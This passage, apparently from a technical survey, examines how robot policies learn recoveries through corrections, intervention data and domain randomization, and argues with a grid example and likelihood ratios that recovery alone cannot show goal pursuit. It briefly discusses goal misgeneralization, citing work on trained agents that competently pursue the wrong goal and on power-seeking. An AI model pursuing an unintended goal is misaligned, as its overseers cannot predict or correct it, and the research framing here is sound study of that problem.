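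When an operator takes over at step t, Hu and colleagues call the movement recovery if it ends among states that the full demonstrations visited before step t, and correction if it ends among states they visited after step t. "Retreat" is a clearer name for recovery, since the movement may undo progress and leaves the task unfinished. To help operators find familiar states, the software overlays a heat map on the camera view, showing where the grippers spent their time in the original demonstrations. Operators must follow every retreat with a correction, and the episode ends as soon as the intervention does. If the episode continued, the later data would come from states that the operator and the policy had produced together, which the policy might never reach alone.

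Going backwards helps because a step can usually start from more positions than it can successfully end in. A shirt can lie on the table in many positions before the robot inserts the hanger, but only a few final positions count as success. Retreating therefore takes less precision and less data to learn than completing the step, and it gives the policy another attempt. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability 0.4, the chance that three attempts all fail is 0.6³, or about 22%, compared with 60% for one. Real attempts are less independent, since a crumpled shirt may stay crumpled.

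Hu and colleagues tested the method in 60 trials each of hanging a shirt, sealing a container with a snap-on lid and packing the takeaway box, and in 100 trials of a simulated assembly task. The shirt-hanging policy succeeded in 78.3% of trials after training on 5 hours of data. They compare this with 75.0% for an earlier system trained on about 89 hours of demonstrations and roughly 63.6% for another trained on 116 hours. The robots and models differed, and the difference between 78.3% and 75.0% means little over 60 trials, but the new policy used far less data. On Hu and colleagues' own robot, the method matched the performance of training on full demonstrations with at most half as much data, and it consistently outperformed HG-DAgger.

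Ordinary datasets contain few retreats. In a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations, Hu and colleagues found a retreat in 3.68% of episodes and a correction in 16.58%. In the simulated task, interventions made without the retreat rule had three to ten frames of correction for every frame of retreat, while those made under the rule had one or two.

The policies that retreated more often also succeeded more often. Hu and colleagues compare this to language models that do better when they reason longer. The comparison is suggestive, but the policies came from successive rounds of training, so those that retreated more had also seen more corrections.

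Xue, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *RESample*, obtain recovery data without a person or a planner, by searching for recoveries in the policy's own behaviour. They first train a "coverage function", a network that estimates how well the successful demonstrations support an action in a given state. Its training target is

coverage now = 1 + γ · (expected coverage at the next step)

with γ below 1. If γ is 0.9, a long run of supported steps approaches a value of 10. Every step counts the same, so there is no bonus for finishing the task. A second term lowers the value of actions that the policy proposes but the demonstrations don't support.

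The software then runs the policy and samples several continuations from it whenever small errors matter, such as when the robot grasps or places an object. A useful continuation first leaves the demonstrated behaviour and then returns to it, so the software scores the early part for low coverage and the later part for high coverage. It keeps the continuation whose lower score is highest. Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1. A continuation that deviates wildly and barely returns might score 0.9 and 0.1, while one that deviates moderately and returns reasonably well scores 0.6 and 0.5. The software keeps the moderate one, after checking that the robot can execute it and that it reaches a recoverable stretch.

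This procedure targets mistakes the policy actually makes, but it can teach only recoveries the policy already produces occasionally. As the algorithm is written, the whole selected run enters the training data, so the policy copies the deviation along with the recovery. DART avoids this by recording the demonstrator's command before adding noise.

Xue and colleagues applied the method to Diffusion Policy, VLA-Adapter and π0, three existing policies that received camera images and a written instruction. LIBERO-Long contains the longest tasks in the LIBERO benchmark.

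| Policy and test | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy, LIBERO average | 77.0% | 89.0% |
| Diffusion Policy, LIBERO-Long | 73.5% | 92.5% |
| VLA-Adapter, LIBERO average | 93.1% | 94.8% |
| VLA-Adapter, LIBERO-Long | 90.8% | 94.0% |
| π0, LIBERO average | 90.9% | 92.9% |
| π0, LIBERO-Long | 79.8% | 87.4% |
| Diffusion Policy, four tasks on a real robot | 40.0% | 56.3% |

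The larger gains on long tasks fit the explanation that the policies had learned to recover, since long tasks offer more chances to go wrong. But the improved policies also trained for longer, and there was apparently no equally long run on the original data for comparison. A further test on LIBERO's spatial tasks compared ways of adding the same proportion of data to Diffusion Policy's training. Success was 68.5% without additions, 73.0% with random actions, 74.8% with unselected runs of the policy and 76.5% with RESample, so careful selection added 1.7 points over unselected runs. Xue and colleagues report 89.0% for the same policy on the same tasks in their main results, and they don't explain the difference.

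### On to the goal

Another way to produce a correction is to specify an outcome and have a teacher find a movement that achieves it. *Recursive Self-Improvement of Visuomotor Policies through Local Recovery Supervision* (Yuzhi Zhang, 2026) does this with an AI agent as the teacher. After a failed grasp, the system specifies a physical relation to establish, such as the gripper holding the object stably. The teacher looks at camera images, computes a movement and executes it, and repeats this until it judges that the relation holds. It doesn't have to follow a demonstrated path, so it can open the gripper, back away and approach from another angle. The original policy then takes over. If it can't make progress within 60 actions, the software restores the state where the teacher stopped, and the teacher continues from there.

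With 27 such corrections added to the training data, a π0 policy succeeded in 88 of 100 simulated scenes. The same policy trained for equally long on the original data succeeded in 78. This is weak evidence for the size of the benefit, because it comes from one training run, the p-value is 0.0755, and the same scenes had been used to choose the starting policy. In an earlier experiment, a smaller network succeeded in 112 of 130 scenes with corrections and 102 after equally long training without them. It had succeeded in 91 before any additional training, so more than half of the improvement came from training for longer. The RESample results seem to lack this comparison with equally long training on the original data.

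The teacher pursued a specified outcome, but the policy never received that specification. It trained on the teacher's movements, paired with camera images and readings of the robot's own state, just as it would have trained on computed movements that return the robot to a path. A policy can therefore copy movements towards a goal without representing the goal.

Some corrections serve two aims. Dai, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Grounded Data Generation for Robust Bimanual Policy Learning*, turn one human demonstration of a two-armed task into thousands of simulated ones. For the riskiest states, the software searches for a better sequence of actions by minimizing

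w₁ · [1 if the task fails] + w₂ · Σ max(0, d − r)² + w₃ · Σ‖u − ū‖²

Here d is the distance from the closest demonstrated state, r is the radius of a tube around the demonstration, u is the new action, and ū is the action it replaces. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set the importance of each term. The first term favours any sequence that completes the task, while the other two favour staying inside the tube and changing the actions little. A successful shortcut outside the tube can therefore score worse than a successful detour inside it. Policies trained on the full set of generated data flipped a box in 93% of simulated runs and 82% of runs on the real robot, compared with 38% and 35% for policies trained on repositioned copies of the demonstration. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the method finds recoveries near the demonstration and is not designed to discover new ways of succeeding.

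### What each kind of correction predicts

The differences show up when the demonstrated path bends. Suppose every demonstration moves a robot's hand 20 cm forward and then 20 cm right to a cup, although nothing blocks the direct route. Halfway through the forward movement, someone pushes the hand 8 cm to the right, so the cup is now 10 cm ahead and 12 cm to the right.

| Where the corrections lead | First movement | Distance to the cup |
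|---|---|---|
| The closest point on the path | Left | About 38 cm |
| A familiar state 5 cm before the push | Left and backwards | About 44 cm |
| The goal | Diagonally forward and right | About 16 cm |

An agent that has learned to return to the path should move left, away from the cup, even though the direct route to the cup is less than half as long. The controller in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* would cut the corner slightly, because it aims a few steps ahead of the closest point on the path. An agent trained on retreats should go back even further. RESample doesn't support a precise prediction, because it rewards a return to any well-demonstrated state and the hand could rejoin the path almost anywhere.

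If the demonstrations had gone straight to the cup, the smooth return to the path and the direct route would look almost the same after a small push. An obstacle inside the bend would also hide the difference, because an agent heading for the cup would have to go around it too. Later tests use curved paths with no obstacle inside the bend.

The predictions are firm only at distances the corrections covered. On the flat arm, *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* typically displaced each joint only as far as it moves in four or five ordinary time steps. Beyond the distances covered, the network has to extrapolate, and the training labels alone don't determine what it will do.

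We can therefore interpret a direct route to the cup only if we know what the agent was trained on. The direct route would be surprising if every correction in training led back to the path, but not if the agent had copied a goal-seeking teacher. A return to the path is weak evidence that the agent doesn't represent a goal, because it could represent the cup and still have learned to reach it by the familiar route.

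## What does domain randomization teach?

Domain randomization means randomly varying a simulator's physics, appearance or disturbances during training. Engineers use it because no simulator matches a real robot exactly, and a policy trained on only one simulated floor may fall over on a real one. If the policy trains on thousands of slightly different floors, the real floor is more likely to resemble one of them. Engineers usually combine domain randomization with reinforcement learning, so the policy has to find recoveries by trial and error instead of learning them from demonstrated or computed examples.

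### The objective

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a target on a table. At the start of each episode, the software drew new values for 95 physical parameters, including the masses of the arm's links, the friction of the puck and the height of the table. Training then looked for the policy with the highest total reward, averaged over all these simulators. If the software also pushes the robot at random, the quantity to maximize becomes

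R(π) = E_μ,w [ E_τ [ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] ]

Here π is the policy, μ is the set of physical parameters, and w lists the time, direction and size of each push. The sum is the reward collected during one run, τ. The inner average is over the runs that π produces under a given μ and w, and the outer average is over the random draws of μ and w.

The averaging affects which behaviour training favours. Suppose a fast gait earns 10 on dry ground and 0 on slippery ground, while a slow gait earns 7 on both. If the two kinds of ground are equally common, the slow gait has the higher average. Similarly, if the robot is hit often enough in training, a gait that survives hits will have a higher average than one that earns slightly more when undisturbed but fails when hit.

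### Pushing legged robots

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, took under 20 minutes to train the four-legged robot ANYmal to cross rough ground and stairs, by simulating 4,096 copies of it at once. Each copy had its own ground friction. Every ten seconds, the software pushed each copy by changing its body's velocity by up to 1 m/s forwards or backwards and up to 1 m/s sideways, to teach it "a more stable stance". Each copy trained for 12 simulated minutes, so the policy learned from roughly 295,000 pushes.

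The main reward term depends on the difference between the robot's horizontal velocity v and the velocity v* that it has been commanded to keep:

exp(−‖v* − v‖² / 0.25)

The reward term equals 1 when the robot's velocity matches the commanded velocity. A sideways push of 1 m/s reduces it to about 0.02, and it stays low until the robot has regained the commanded velocity. If the body touches the ground, the episode ends and the robot receives no more reward. Both effects favour policies that make the robot regain its balance quickly.

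Training rewards only the robot's velocity, and the policy does not receive the robot's position as an input. If a push moves the robot half a metre to the left, it can still earn full reward by walking on along a parallel line. An onlooker who saw it recover might mistake this for determination to reach a particular place.

Pushes are now a routine part of training for walking robots. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained two models of humanoid robot with a push every 5 to 10 seconds, or every 1 to 3 seconds in a harder version. Episodes last up to 20 seconds, so a robot in the harder version can be pushed ten or more times before it starts again. The learning algorithm that Rudin and colleagues had used struggled with these frequent pushes, while two newer algorithms handled them. *MorFiC* (2026), *HoloMotion-1 Technical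 Report* (2026) and *Push the Limit* (2026), which is about a sprinting humanoid, give both the size of the pushes and the interval between them.

| Work | Largest horizontal push | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rudin and colleagues | 1.0 m/s on each axis | 10 s |
| *MorFiC* | 1.0 m/s | 15 s |
| *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* | 0.5 m/s on each axis | 1–3 s |
| *Push the Limit* | 1.0 m/s on each axis | 5–10 s |

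The last two also make the robot's body rotate suddenly. *HuMBLE* (2026) states that its randomization, which includes random blows to the torso, is partly meant to "foster robust recovery behaviors". When a modern walking robot stays upright after a kick, the first thing to check is how hard it was kicked in simulation during training.

### Reward selects the response

In DART and the other methods that copy corrections, every displaced state comes with a movement that someone labelled as correct. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries slightly random movements, and the algorithm compares the reward that follows with a second network's prediction. If a step to the left is followed by more reward than predicted, the algorithm makes that step more likely in similar states.

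Training with domain randomization can produce responses that nobody thought of. Peng and colleagues rewarded their arm only for having the puck at the target, and it learned to press on one edge of the puck, tip it up slightly and slide it into place. It also learned to correct overshoots. Rudin and colleagues did not specify a gait, but their policies always ended up trotting, sometimes dragging a leg.

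In the cart example from the discussion of noise injection, the steering rule u = −kx turns a sideways offset of x into (1.2 − k)x at the next step. Suppose the reward at each step is −x². If the cart starts on the line and nothing pushes it, every value of k gives the same reward. With random pushes, the best value is 1.2, which returns the cart to the line in one step. A learner that copied the demonstrator would settle near her value of 0.7. Training on reward gives a better correction than hers, but the policy is still a single number, k.

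The reward function is used to choose that number during training, but it plays no part afterwards, when Rudin and colleagues fix the policy and install it on the robot. A policy trained by reward may represent the rewarded outcome, or it may be a set of good reactions with no internal variable for that outcome. We can't tell which of these happened just from knowing that reward shaped the policy.

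The reward affects what we can learn from the bent-path test in the previous section. If the reward depends only on reaching the cup quickly, training favours the direct route after a push, even for a policy that merely reacts to what it sees. A direct route would then be only weak evidence that the policy represents a goal.

### Caution or adaptation

Training over many simulators can produce a cautious policy that does tolerably well in all of them. It can also produce a policy with memory, which infers the current physics from recent experience and adjusts to it.

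Suppose the offset grows by 20% per step for some carts and doubles for others. A fixed k of 1.6 works for both, but it leaves 40% of the offset after every step, because the first kind of cart overshoots the line and the second falls short. A policy that remembers its last offset and command can calculate the growth factor after one step, set k equal to it and remove the rest of the offset at the next step. Memory can also be necessary. If the offset of the second kind of cart grew by a factor of 3.5, k would have to lie between 2.5 and 4.5 for that cart and between 0.2 and 2.2 for the first, so no fixed value would work. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) describes collections of systems that no fixed linear rule can stabilize but a rule that uses past observations can. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*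 (Chen, Hu and Jin, 2021), a more general analysis of the gap between simulated and real performance, also stresses the importance of memory.

The experimental results mostly support this. Peng and colleagues compared a policy with an LSTM, a network layer whose memory updates at every step, to policies without one. On the real robot arm, the LSTM policy succeeded in 89% of 28 trials. A memoryless policy succeeded in 67% of 12 trials when trained with randomization and failed all 10 when trained without it. With so few trials, the benefit of memory is uncertain, but the benefit of randomization is clear. The LSTM policy still succeeded in 91% of trials after the experimenters changed how the puck slid by attaching a packet of crisps to the bottom.

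*Robust Reinforcement Learning-Based Locomotion for Resource-Constrained Quadrupeds with Exteroceptive Sensing* (2025) found that policies for a small four-legged robot performed inconsistently under wide randomization when they had no record of past observations. But memory doesn't always help. Rudin and colleagues tried several ways of giving their policy information about the robot's recent motor behaviour, and none improved final performance.

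### The Rubik's Cube hand

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) is still the most detailed study of adaptation. It describes an LSTM policy trained entirely in simulation to turn a Rubik's Cube with a five-fingered robot hand. Ordinary software worked out the solution and gave the policy one subgoal at a time, either to rotate the top face by 90 degrees or to flip the whole cube to put another face on top. The policy received a reward for moving closer to the subgoal, a bonus of 5 for reaching it and a penalty of 20 for dropping the cube. Training took several months and used about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

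The ranges of the random parameters widened automatically, in a procedure that the team called automatic domain randomization:

1. Each parameter starts at a single value, measured on the real robot where possible, so at first there is only one simulator.
2. The software picks a parameter and sets it to the upper or lower end of its current range. It draws all the others at random.
3. The policy attempts the task in that simulator, and the software records how many subgoals it reaches.
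4. After enough attempts at that end of the range, the software compares the average with two thresholds. Above the higher threshold, it moves the end outwards by a fixed step. Below the lower one, it moves the end inwards.

By the end of training, gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s², the width of the cube from 4.9 to 6.6 cm and its mass from 36 to 158 g. On a simpler task, turning a block to a given orientation, a policy trained this way reached an average of 13.3 targets in a row on the real hand, compared with 2.7 for a policy trained for the same time with manually set ranges. On the Rubik's Cube, the best policy completed an average of 26.8 rotations and flips before it failed or reached the limit of 50. In two of ten trials it completed all 43 moves of a full scramble, which is as hard as solving the cube.

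Akkaya and colleagues tested whether the policy adapted while it was running. They ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand only had to flip the cube, up to 50 times. Without interference, the first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average, and later flips settled at about 4 seconds. They then interfered in one of three ways after the 10th and 30th flips.

- **Memory reset.** They erased the contents of the LSTM and left the physics alone. The next flip took longer, and the times then fell again. The delay was much smaller than at the start of a trial, probably because the cube was already lying well in the hand, and the policy hardly ever dropped it.
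- **Changed physics.** They drew new values for all the random parameters and left the memory alone. Flips slowed and then sped up again, but failures were more common than after a memory reset. The memory now held information about the wrong physics, so the policy at first made movements suited to conditions that no longer existed.
- **Disabled joint.** They stopped a randomly chosen joint from moving. The failure rate jumped and then gradually fell. Even so, the policy never quite caught up with trials in which the joint had been disabled from the beginning, and those never fully matched trials with a healthy hand.

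The average times include only trials that reached 50 flips. Otherwise the hardest simulators would have dropped out of the average early, and the times would have seemed to improve even if the policy had learned nothing.

The memory reset is the most informative of the three, because it changed nothing outside the network. If flips slow down when the memory is empty and speed up as it refills, the memory must contain something that helps. Akkaya and colleagues looked for it by training small networks to predict the physics from the LSTM's contents. At the start of a run, the predictions were close to chance. Within a few seconds, the networks correctly classified the cube as larger or smaller than average more than 80% of the time, but their accuracy for its mass reached only 50–60%. For the block task, accuracy for size rose from 68% to 83% as the training ranges widened. The policies with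 wider ranges had also trained for longer, so the wider ranges may not explain the whole increase.

### What the hand leaves open

These tests are good evidence that the policy estimated its physical circumstances and adjusted to them. The researchers' claim is also about this, since they define the learning they were looking for as learning about the dynamics of the environment. They suspect that this learning arises when the simulators vary too much for a network to memorize a solution for each. Their idea is related to the broader argument that enough variation forces an agent to learn a world model.

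But none of the three interventions changed the hand's task. A policy that estimates the cube's size and then applies the reactions that were rewarded in training for cubes of that size would show the same delays and recoveries. It would resemble the cart that works out its growth factor and sets k to match.

The engineers gave the hand a variable for its immediate target. At every step, the policy receives the desired orientation of the cube and the desired angles of its faces, and a new target leads to different movements. It also receives a noisy measurement of the difference between the current state and the target. A policy could act to reduce that difference, as a thermostat does with temperature. Only the solving software has to keep track of the more distant outcome, the finished puzzle.

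Two observations of the real hand look more like determination. When it accidentally turned the wrong face, it usually turned it back and then resumed the original subgoal. But its inputs included the desired face angles, and training had rewarded it for moving closer to them. Akkaya and colleagues also put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together, covered it with a blanket and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand still managed several rotations and flips under each condition. They did not measure how well it did, and they write that it "was clearly not trained on" these disturbances.

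That is true of the giraffe, but the simulator had applied random forces and twists to every piece of the cube. It had also varied the friction of the hand and mixed random commands into the policy's own. The pokes and the glove were therefore new to the policy, but their physical effects were probably familiar. This is less clear for the tied fingers, and the blanket mainly tested the separate network that located the cube from camera images.

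### Robust walking without randomization

Policies can recover from pushes without deliberate randomization during training. Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, trained the four-legged robot Laikago to walk, trot and pace in a simulator with fixed physics and no pushes. The policies worked on the real robot straight away, although earlier researchers had needed randomization and further adaptation for the same robot model. In simulation, the trotting policies withstood a steady sideways push of 50 newtons for five seconds, and the real robot stayed upright when people shoved it.

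To explain the conflict with the earlier work, the team removed two features of their design. One version of the pacing policy no longer received the velocity of the robot's body, and one version of the trotting policy used much stiffer motor control. They trained each with and without randomized mass, inertia, motor gain and latency (the delay before a command takes effect). They left out pushes to see whether practice with one kind of variation would help with another.

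| Policy | Sideways push withstood | Latency withstood | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace, original design | 43 N | 17 ms | Worked |
| Pace, no body velocity | 22 N | 12 ms | Failed |
| Pace, no body velocity, randomized | 13 N | 38 ms | Failed |
| Trot, original design | 50 N | 17 ms | Worked |
| Trot, stiff motors | 18 N | 17 ms | Failed |
| Trot, stiff motors, randomized | 12 N | 41 ms | Failed |

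Randomization varied latency but not pushes. It made the policies much more tolerant of latency and, if anything, less tolerant of pushes. The real robot's latency was under 4 milliseconds, so the extra tolerance was useless. The pacing policy without body velocity couldn't sense how fast it was moving sideways, and it still fell when pushes were added to its training. In the original design, randomization also made the trotting robot more cautious, and its top speed dropped from 1.1 to 0.9 m/s. Xie and colleagues conclude that engineers should randomize only parameters that matter. They count a test as passed if the robot stays balanced for more than ten seconds, even if it doesn't follow the commanded speed, so these results show whether the robot stays upright, not whether it reaches a target.

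*Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) also reports that wide ranges make policies conservative, even with RMA, a method that adapts to the current physics. The 2025 study of the small four-legged robot found that narrower ranges led to faster learning and higher reward in simulation, though the researchers still considered wide ranges necessary for the real robot.

The need for randomization seems to depend on the robot and the task. Seo and colleagues found that randomized physics and pushes made humanoids more stable when they copied human movements such as dancing, whereas an earlier method had used as little randomization as possible. Xie and colleagues had expected more trouble with more dynamic movements. *VIRAL* (2025) reports that success fell by 35% without any visual randomization for a humanoid that relies on camera images. That comparison favours randomization, because the tests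 were run in a simulator with all the visual variations switched on. None of these studies repeats Xie and colleagues' comparison on the same robot.

Reinforcement learning introduces disturbances, so Laikago practiced recovering its balance even though nobody pushed it in training. While the policy was learning, the software added random variation to every action, which made the robot constantly stumble slightly and have to steady itself. Its resistance to pushes may therefore be no better evidence of goal pursuit than the other robots' behavior.

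The operators also found that they could make Laikago walk sideways, which it had never trained to do, by adding a false value to its measured sideways velocity. When the measurement showed a drift to the left, the robot walked to the right at the same speed, which brought the measured velocity to zero. A feedback rule that cancels measured sideways velocity would explain this, and the same rule would resist a shove. Xie and colleagues attribute the sideways walking to similar states that the random actions had produced in training. A policy has therefore practised with more disturbances than the ones engineers added on purpose.

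## Why can recovery from familiar disturbances not reveal a goal?

An agent trained by any of the methods described so far should recover from familiar disturbances whether or not it represents a goal. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes this precise:

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(recovery | goal pursuit) / P(recovery | trained correction)

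The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed result if the system is pursuing a goal, divided by its probability if the system is only applying corrections it learned in training. If recovery has probability 0.95 under both explanations, the ratio is 1, so an observer who starts at even odds between them is still at even odds after one recovery or a thousand. A failure to recover doesn't change the odds either, because 0.05 divided by 0.05 is also 1.

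Recovery can still be evidence against mere replay. If an agent that only replays its movements gets through a disturbance 5% of the time, a single recovery shifts the odds against replay by a factor of 19.

In practice the two probabilities will rarely be equal. Suppose the probability of recovery is 0.95 under goal pursuit and 0.94 under trained correction. A hundred independent recoveries then shift the odds toward goal pursuit by a factor of just under 3. But nobody can estimate these probabilities to within one percentage point, and if the true values are the other way round, the same hundred recoveries are evidence against a goal, so collecting more recoveries of the same kind doesn't solve the problem.

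### Three policies on a grid

A small example shows which tests do help. An agent on a grid moves one cell up, down, left or right at each step, and stays where it is if it walks into the edge. Coordinates give the column first, then the row. Columns run from 0 to 25, and row 0 is at the bottom.

During training, the goal is always at (20, 0). A demonstrator starts at (0, 0) and walks right along row 0. Occasionally a push moves her up by one or two rows, and she walks straight back down before continuing. The run ends when she reaches the goal, so the last recorded action is "right" at column 19. After enough demonstrations, the data cover columns 0 to 19 of rows 0 to 2, with "right" in the 20 cells of row 0 and "down" in the 40 cells of rows 1 and 2.

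Three policies fit these data perfectly:

- The copier finds the recorded cell nearest to its own position and repeats the action recorded there.
- The goal-seeker takes a shortest path to wherever it sees the goal.
- The place-seeker takes a shortest path to the remembered location (20, 0) and stops there.

When two moves are equally good, the goal-seeker and the place-seeker both move vertically first. The policies respond to four tests as follows.

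| Test | Copier | Goal-seeker | Place-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push to (10, 2) | Reaches goal in 12 steps | Reaches goal in 12 steps | Reaches goal in 12 steps |
| Push to (10, 5) | Reaches goal in 15 steps | Reaches goal in 15 steps | Reaches goal in 15 steps |
| Goal moved to (20, 6), start at (0, 0) | Fails, ends at (25, 0) | Reaches goal in 26 steps | Fails, stops at (20, 0) |
| Start at (23, 0), goal at (20, 0) | Fails, ends at (25, 0) | Reaches goal in 3 steps | Reaches goal in 3 steps |

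The push to (10, 5) is off-distribution, since no demonstration went above row 2. But the nearest recorded cell is (10, 2), where the action is "down", so the copier walks down five rows and then right ten columns, which happens to be a shortest path to the goal. An experimenter could truthfully report that the agent recovered from a push more than twice as large as any in training, but the likelihood ratio would still be 1.

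A useful test has to lead the agent into a discriminating state, where trained corrections and goal pursuit predict different actions. The cell (10, 5) is not such a state. Neither are most cells in row 0 when the goal is at (20, 6), because walking right is also part of a shortest path to the new goal. A goal-seeker that happened to go right first would look like the other two policies for 20 steps. At (20, 0), it would have to turn upwards, while the place-seeker would stop and the copier would carry on to the edge because its nearest recorded cell is now (19, 0).

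If the experimenter records only whether the agent reached the goal, she might conclude that neither the copier nor the place-seeker has a goal, because both fail when the goal moves. Starting them at (23, 0) corrects this mistake. The copier walks away from (20, 0), while the place-seeker turns round and walks back to it. The place-seeker therefore does have a goal, which is to reach (20, 0) and not the goal she had in mind.

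She could also have noticed the difference by watching where the two policies ended up after the goal moved, but that depends on a detail of the training data. If the demonstrator had waited at the goal and the data included "stay" at (20, 0), the copier would have stopped there too. It would still have failed from (23, 0), where it would have stayed put. If a demonstrator had once overshot the goal and the data included "left" at (21, 0), the copier would have walked back from (23, 0) and passed. As with the bent path to the cup, the test result means little to someone who doesn't know the training data.

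### Goals that training leaves open

The goal-seeker and the place-seeker are indistinguishable in training because the goal never moved. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both under every condition training covers. The paper proves that if a training method could produce any agent that is fully capable in training, and the two goals diverge substantially elsewhere, the method may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal. This result concerns agents that competently pursue some goal, but the copier is a further possibility because it also does everything right in training.

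*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines the "training-compatible goal set" as all the reward functions that fit a trained agent's actions in the states it visited during training. Its example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin at the end of the level. Both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" are in the set. When experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

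On the grid, the set includes a goal that the four tests can't detect, the corner (25, 0). An agent heading for that corner would pass through (20, 0), and in training the run would end there. If it also moved vertically first, it would match the copier step for step in all four tests. Failing the last two tests is therefore evidence against the goal-seeker and the place-seeker, but doesn't prove that the agent has no goal. A short wall across row 0 at column 22 would separate the remaining candidates, because the corner-seeker would go round it and the copier would keep walking into it.

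In principle, experimenters who can design any environment they like can identify an agent's goal from its behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states that this requires an agent that observes everything, maximizes its utility optimally and generalizes perfectly to new environments. The copier doesn't meet these conditions, and the experimenter is trying to find out whether a trained agent resembles it.

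Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise a more basic objection. If a mouse runs to a piece of cheese, is its goal that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger? Would it run after a new piece that replaced the old one? They conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that a measurement only shows how well some formal model fits the system. The likelihood argument can accept most of this, because it needs hypotheses that predict different moves but doesn't require one of them to be the uniquely correct description. But the objection shows why "the agent wants to reach the goal" is too vague to test. This claim doesn't predict what the agent will do when the goal is moved until someone specifies whether "the goal" means the visible object or the usual place.

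Knowing the goal may not be enough to predict behaviour in new conditions either. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) describe a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how each works out for its usual patients. They ask what it would choose for new patients whose blood pressure a second drug keeps fixed. They construct two causal models that make the same predictions for the usual patients but different ones for the new patients. Under one model, the first treatment gives a good result in 20% of the new patients and the second in 80%. Under the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. An observer who knows only the system's goal and past behaviour can't tell which model it has learned, so she can't predict its choice.

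Bellot and colleagues also derive a criterion for when an observer can rule out a choice. This criterion is generally easier to meet if the new condition was already common in training. This creates a dilemma for anyone testing for goals, because the tests with the most predictable outcomes tend to be those in which the competing explanations predict the same behavior.

### Updating on a test that does discriminate

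Suppose an experimenter has found a test that leads to a discriminating state. She estimates that the agent will recover with probability 0.8 if it pursues a goal and 0.1 if it has only trained corrections. Starting from even odds, one success gives 0.8/0.1, or 8 to 1 in favour of goal pursuit, and one failure gives 0.9/0.2, or 4.5 to 1 in favour of trained correction. If the trials are independent, three successes give 8³, or 512 to 1 in favour of goal pursuit, and two successes and a failure give 8²/4.5, or about 14 to 1.

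These probabilities are invented, and real ones would have to come from experience with agents whose training is known. That could take work on the scale of *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trained agents in over 100 ways and tested each in over 250 new environments to find out whether knowing an agent's training is enough to predict what it will pursue. The value of 0.1 also assumes that trained corrections usually fail outside the trained range. That assumption needs experimental support for each kind of agent, and the copier's return from (10, 5) shows that it can be false.

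The figure of 512 to 1 depends on the three successes being independent, and repeats of one test are not. All three policies on the grid are deterministic, so an agent that walks back from (23, 0) once will do so every time, and the second and third trials add no evidence. More generally, a probability of 0.1 may reflect uncertainty about which corrections the agent learned. Perhaps one in ten agents with only trained corrections has learned a rule such as "go left if you are past column 20", which works every time, while the other nine always fail. Three successes in a row then have a probability of 0.1 under trained correction, not 0.001. If the 0.8 similarly means that 80% of goal-pursuing agents are skilled enough to pass every time, the odds after three successes are still 8 to 1.

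If the agent or its surroundings vary randomly, we learn slightly more from repeating the test, but mostly about how reliably this agent passes this test. Small variations of the test have the same weakness. For example, an agent with the "go left" rule passes whether it starts at (22, 0), (23, 0) or (24, 0). Moving the goal and blocking the path with a wall are better additions, because no single rule is likely to pass all of these tests by luck.

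A failure is also ambiguous, because an agent can have a goal and lack the skill to reach it. Arghal and colleagues make this point about behavioural tests generally, and Rajcic and Søgaard complain that measures of goal-directedness tend to confuse having a goal with being able to reach it. On the grid, an agent may fail to reach (20, 6) because it has never seen the goal in the upper rows and doesn't recognize it there.

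Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, propose a correction that also makes sense for other agents. They define goal-directedness as

(R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

where R is the agent's average performance, R₀ is the performance of random actions, and R_c is what an agent with the same skills would achieve if it used them fully. Suppose random actions succeed in 10% of trials, and the agent's skills would allow it to succeed in 60%. If it does succeed in 60%, it scores 1, the value for full goal-directedness, although it fails in four trials out of ten. Everitt and colleagues estimate R_c by testing the necessary skills separately. For the moved goal, an experimenter could check whether the agent can detect a goal in row 6 and whether it can walk up a column.

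Such checks change the likelihoods. If they suggest that a goal-pursuing agent would reach the new location in only 30% of trials, compared with 10% for an agent without the goal, a failure is weak evidence against goal pursuit, with a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78 to 1. A success still favors goal pursuit by 3 to 1.

### Why a better score doesn't solve the problem

It might seem that a more careful measure of behaviour could extract the answer from ordinary runs. The measure of MacDermott and colleagues, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is a good test of this idea because its definition is precise. For a policy π, a candidate utility function U and a choice among n actions at each step, it can be written as

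MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π [ Σₜ ( log π_β(aₜ | sₜ) − log(1/n) ) ]

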